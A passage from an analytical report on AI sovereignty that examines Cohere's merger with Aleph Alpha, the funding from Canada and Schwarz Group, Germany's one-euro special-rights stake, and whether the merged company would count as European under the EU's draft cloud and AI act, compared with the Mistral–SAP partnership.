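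When LG CNS announced the model in July 2025, it said the model outperformed GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Daum's *LG CNS debuts new LLM beating GPT-4o*. The results in the later paper were more mixed. On LG CNS's own test of business and finance tasks, the joint model scored 4.85, well above Command A's 2.67 and GPT-4o's 2.56 but below Claude's 5.04. In a Korean conversation test, it scored below GPT-4o and Claude, and slightly below Command A.

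LG CNS also signed a contract on 29 May 2025, worth about 30 billion won, to build an AI platform for South Korea's foreign ministry, according to Financial News' *LG CNS Wins 30 Billion Won 'Ministry of Foreign Affairs AI Platform'* (2025). It planned to install a multilingual model developed with Cohere alongside EXAONE, a Korean model from its sister company LG AI Research, on a private cloud that only the ministry can access (Financial News, 2025). If LG CNS carried out this plan, the ministry is using a Cohere-based model with diplomatic material. The 30 billion won pays for the whole platform, and Cohere's share is not public.

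South Korea is stricter when it pays for a national model. Its National AI Foundation Model project is for models that developers build from scratch with domestic technology, according to The Korea Times' *LG unveils 750 bil.-parameter frontier AI model K-EXAONE 2.0* (2026). LG AI Research developed K-EXAONE 2.0 to submit to that project. A model based on Command A would not fit that description, even after extensive training in Korean.

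## Germany, the Aleph Alpha merger and the test of ownership

In Germany, Cohere is taking over Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg-based company that Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded in 2019. People initially saw it as Germany's answer to OpenAI. It has since given up developing large language models to concentrate on specialised applications, according to Mukherjee and Pasquini of Reuters. The Next Web describes it as a systems integrator, a company that gets AI working inside an organisation regardless of who built the model.

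### From announcement to signature

The companies announced their plan in Berlin on 24 April 2026. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, attended. Their governments had signed a Sovereign Technology Alliance earlier that year to build AI capacity that does not depend on a handful of American providers. Wildberger said Germany was open to more such alliances.

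On 16 September the companies signed a definitive agreement, which Cohere said still needed final regulatory approvals. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reported that the deal should close later in the year. According to Stan, it had not closed by 5 October. On 26 November Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, wrote only that the companies had agreed to combine, so the merger is probably not complete.

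The companies did not disclose a price. The German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the combined company would be worth about US$20 billion, with Cohere's shareholders getting about 90% of it and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. The combined company will operate as Cohere, with more than 1,000 employees, headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a research centre in Heidelberg.

Reporters call this an acquisition mainly because of the 90% share. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, came close to calling it one when he told Reuters, "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere" (Mukherjee and Ersen, 2026). A source familiar with the deal told BetaKit that Cohere was buying the smaller company. The Next Web suggests that both governments needed the word "merger" for political reasons.

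The reported valuation supports the same conclusion. The 10% share held by Aleph Alpha's owners would be worth US$2 billion of the US$20 billion total, less than the company's valuation of about €2.7 billion (US$3 billion) after its November 2023 funding round. Cohere's owners would hold about US$18 billion, up from a valuation of about US$7 billion in September 2025. The Next Web calls the US$20 billion a premium over both companies' last valuations, but on these figures the whole premium goes to Cohere's owners.

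Aleph Alpha's managers will have some influence. Gomez will remain chief executive, but Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will become chief operating officer, and Weinbach chief research officer.

### What each side gets

The merger gives Cohere a way into the German public sector. Aleph Alpha has long-standing relationships with public bodies there and knows European regulation, although the April announcement named none of its public clients. Gomez also mentioned Aleph Alpha's experience with small language models and European languages, according to heise's *AI Collaboration*. In return, Aleph Alpha gets a partner that still trains large models and has customers on several continents.

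The third party to the deal is Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland. Its technology arm, Schwarz Digits, runs the cloud service STACKIT. The companies announced in Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) that Schwarz would lead Cohere's next funding round with €500 million (about US$600 million) in "structured financing", a term that can cover shares, debt or both. They also plan to offer Cohere's technology on STACKIT.

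Schwarz already owned part of Aleph Alpha, so it will be a shareholder in the merged company. It is also investing new money and will host the company's machines. heise thinks the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz, and points out that Schwarz's cloud business benefits when customers leave American providers.

For a German ministry, STACKIT could be the most useful part of the arrangement. A German company would hold the data and run the machines, which addresses two of the concerns behind the word "sovereign". Using STACKIT would not change who owns Cohere or its model weights. Chadwick promised to work with European infrastructure and maintain European sovereignty requirements, but heise noted in April that there were no standard rules for this.

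### The German government as customer and shareholder

The Next Web reported in April that the German government was "set to become an anchor customer", and called this the deal's most significant structural feature. But the article cited no contract, and the companies mentioned no government order in their announcement. Neither minister announced one in the remarks that Reuters and heise reported.

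Solomon said in Berlin that Canada supports its champions, for example with government contracts, but there is no public sign that Germany has done the same. The German government's role as anchor customer is best treated as a political expectation until a German authority publishes an order that specifies a price and a service. Aleph Alpha's existing public contracts would bring Cohere some German government business, but they are not a new commitment by Berlin.

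The government's role as a shareholder is better documented. In a September press release, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". On 26 November the digital ministry confirmed a report in Der Spiegel that Germany would take a stake with far-reaching special rights in Cohere for a symbolic one euro. The finance ministry has approved the plan.

This is probably the mechanism behind the September promise. A token share carries almost no votes, so a government that holds one gets its power from rights attached to the share or written into a separate agreement. In other companies, such "golden shares" have let governments block a sale or a change of headquarters. The German government has not published its rights in Cohere, so it is unclear whether they include a veto.

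A ministry spokesman described some of what Cohere has promised in return. The company will help make Germany more competitive in AI and will secure jobs, research and investment there, according to Knauth. The spokesman called these promises "governance guarantees" that protect digital sovereignty, but they mostly concern the German economy. Cohere could keep every promised job in Heidelberg and still have to obey a Canadian court. Sovereignty would be better protected by a right to stop a sale of Cohere, or to keep using the models after one.

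The German ministry said it was examining a larger stake, and *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026) also reports that a much larger one is under review.

### Canada's C$1.6 billion

Canada moved first and committed far more money. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney committed up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.14 billion) for shares in Cohere. The government will pay in stages, with regular reports on whether the company is keeping its promises. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must by 2030 create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) to additional computing infrastructure there. It must also remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada.

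The money is part of Cohere's Series E funding round, in which the company hopes to raise up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion). Dina (2026), in *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E*, reports that Cohere has completed only a first close, meaning that a first group of investors has signed. The company would not say how much they committed, though Chadwick told Bloomberg it was "most of it". Nvidia and the Canadian telecoms group Bell are also investing. The investors' exact shares of the round are not public, which is why *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) corrected its headline.

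Cohere gives its valuation as C$35.7 billion, while Bloomberg gives US$20.5 billion before the new money. The two figures agree if Cohere's includes the full C$7 billion of new money. At Cohere's figure, Canada's C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company if it gets ordinary shares. That stake is too small to control Cohere by votes, so Ottawa's influence, like Berlin's, depends on the conditions it sets.

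Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, calls Canada's stake probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company. Policy specialists have questioned whether a government should bet so much on one company, or pick winners at all. Venture capitalists asked Scott what milestones Cohere has to reach and what control the government gets. The published conditions only partly answer these questions, because they do not specify how much money is due at each stage or what happens if Cohere misses a target.

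The government replies that this is a commercial investment made alongside private investors, and that Canadians will share in any profit. Carney argued the country needs technology that lets businesses and governments control where sensitive data is and who can see it. The staged payments also give Ottawa some protection, since it can presumably hold back later instalments. Solomon has said that the government will take stakes in other companies after Cohere.

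The private investors are some evidence that the price is not simply a subsidy. Cohere also says that its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September and that its customer count rose twentyfold to 300. But an ordinary investor would not usually insist on Canadian jobs and a Canadian headquarters. Those conditions make sense as industrial policy, and the government would be more convincing if it defended them that way.

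They could also conflict with Cohere's promises to Germany. Cohere now owes jobs, research and investment to two governments, and has a headquarters in each country. This is easy to manage while the company is growing. If it had to close a laboratory, Ottawa could withhold unpaid instalments and Berlin could use its special rights, though it is unclear what those are.

### Would the merged company count as European?

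The European Union is preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) that would grade providers by how sovereign they are, which could settle the matter for some public contracts. In April, heise reported that the EU planned to launch the initiative at the end of May, and in October Stan still described it as a law Europe was writing. Its requirements may therefore change.

CADA has four tiers, which would govern sensitive public work in areas such as health, finance and the courts. Stan reports that the highest requires EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from the law of non-EU countries. The merged company would struggle with all of these:

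| Top-tier requirement | The merged company | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU ownership | Cohere's existing shareholders get about 90% | Fails |
| EU control | Canadian incorporation, a headquarters in Toronto and Gomez as chief executive | Fails, unless Germany's special rights are much stronger than they appear |
| EU-national staff | More than 1,000 employees in Europe and North America | Fails for the whole company, but a team of EU nationals could run a particular service |
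| Independence from non-EU law | Canadian law applies, and American law may apply through its American offices | Fails |

The merger fails most clearly on ownership. If the 90–10 split applies before the new funding, Aleph Alpha's shareholders would have about 8% of the company after a full C$7 billion round. Schwarz's €500 million would buy a little over 2% more if all of it went into shares. Even if all these shareholders are European, together they would own only about a tenth of the company. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that Cohere has more than 60 investors. Some of the others may be European, but they would need to hold another 40% to give Europeans a majority.

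Canada's conditions make the second and fourth rows hard to change. Cohere could hire more Europeans or move more research to Heidelberg, but it cannot become a German company without breaking its agreement with the Canadian government.

The merged company would have its best chance in a lower tier that has requirements for where the data is and who operates the service but accepts a foreign owner. It could probably qualify by offering its models on STACKIT, with EU nationals running them. A tier that dropped the ownership requirement but still demanded independence from non-EU law would be harder to meet, because Cohere would remain a Canadian company with American offices.

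Schwarz Digits might reach the top tier where Cohere fails if it acted as the provider, running a licensed copy of a Cohere model on its own cloud with its own staff, much as Fujitsu supplies Takane in Japan. This would work only if CADA grades the company that operates the service without also grading the model's developer.

Ownership already matters to some European governments. In May 2026 the Dutch investment-screening office blocked the American company Kyndryl's €100 million purchase of Solvinity, which runs the cloud behind the Netherlands' digital identity system. The German government, however, has welcomed Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha. A Canadian buyer may worry European officials less than an American one, but according to Stan, CADA's top tier makes no exception for friendly countries.

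### A trusted ally or another foreign supplier

Supporters of the merger think this is the wrong kind of test. Gomez told Fortune (2026) that democracies should share capacity through trusted partnerships and put their money into a few companies: "We have to back champions and not spread our bets." Wildberger made a similar case in Berlin, saying that Germany needed to take a different path from the United States, through partnerships.

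A good practical argument for this is that an American restriction like the one on Mythos would not necessarily affect a Canadian supplier. Germany is also giving up less than the sale of its best-known AI company suggests, because Aleph Alpha had already abandoned the large models that would have made it a domestic alternative. If it had stayed independent, it might have ended up helping German ministries install American models.

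Critics can reply that Germany is exchanging one foreign dependence for another. The Next Web doubts that a company with "90% Canadian ownership" and leaders in Toronto counts as European. That description overstates Canada's share, since Cohere's existing shareholders include Nvidia and other American investors. Canada is also closely tied to the United States, as heise notes, and might be pressed to follow American restrictions in a serious dispute between Washington and Europe.

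Both sides have a point. A second foreign supplier makes Germany less vulnerable to any one government, but it does not give Germany the ability to train the next model itself. The size of the benefit depends on whether German authorities can switch suppliers, which requires Berlin to keep more than one.

In November 2025 the French and German governments announced plans to form a partnership with Mistral and SAP, Germany's largest software company. According to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a press release from Germany's digital ministry, the partners would add AI to the software that public administrations use to manage money, staff and purchasing. The AI would classify invoices and help with audits, and AI agents would help civil servants draft documents and help citizens check whether they are eligible for a service. The governments planned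 to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026 and introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030, under a board chaired by ministers from both countries.

This is a more detailed plan for government use than anything Berlin has published about Cohere. Mistral also starts from a better position under CADA's ownership rules, and it has money to compete: Riehl reports that it raised €3 billion at a €21 billion valuation in September 2026. SAP has been on both sides, since it was an early backer of Aleph Alpha.

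Wildberger has called Mistral and SAP proof that Europe can build a sovereign digital administration, and the merged Cohere a future "global AI champion". Gomez would presumably prefer Germany to concentrate its orders on one supplier. But for a government worried about being cut off, buying from both is safer, provided it designs its systems to run either company's models.
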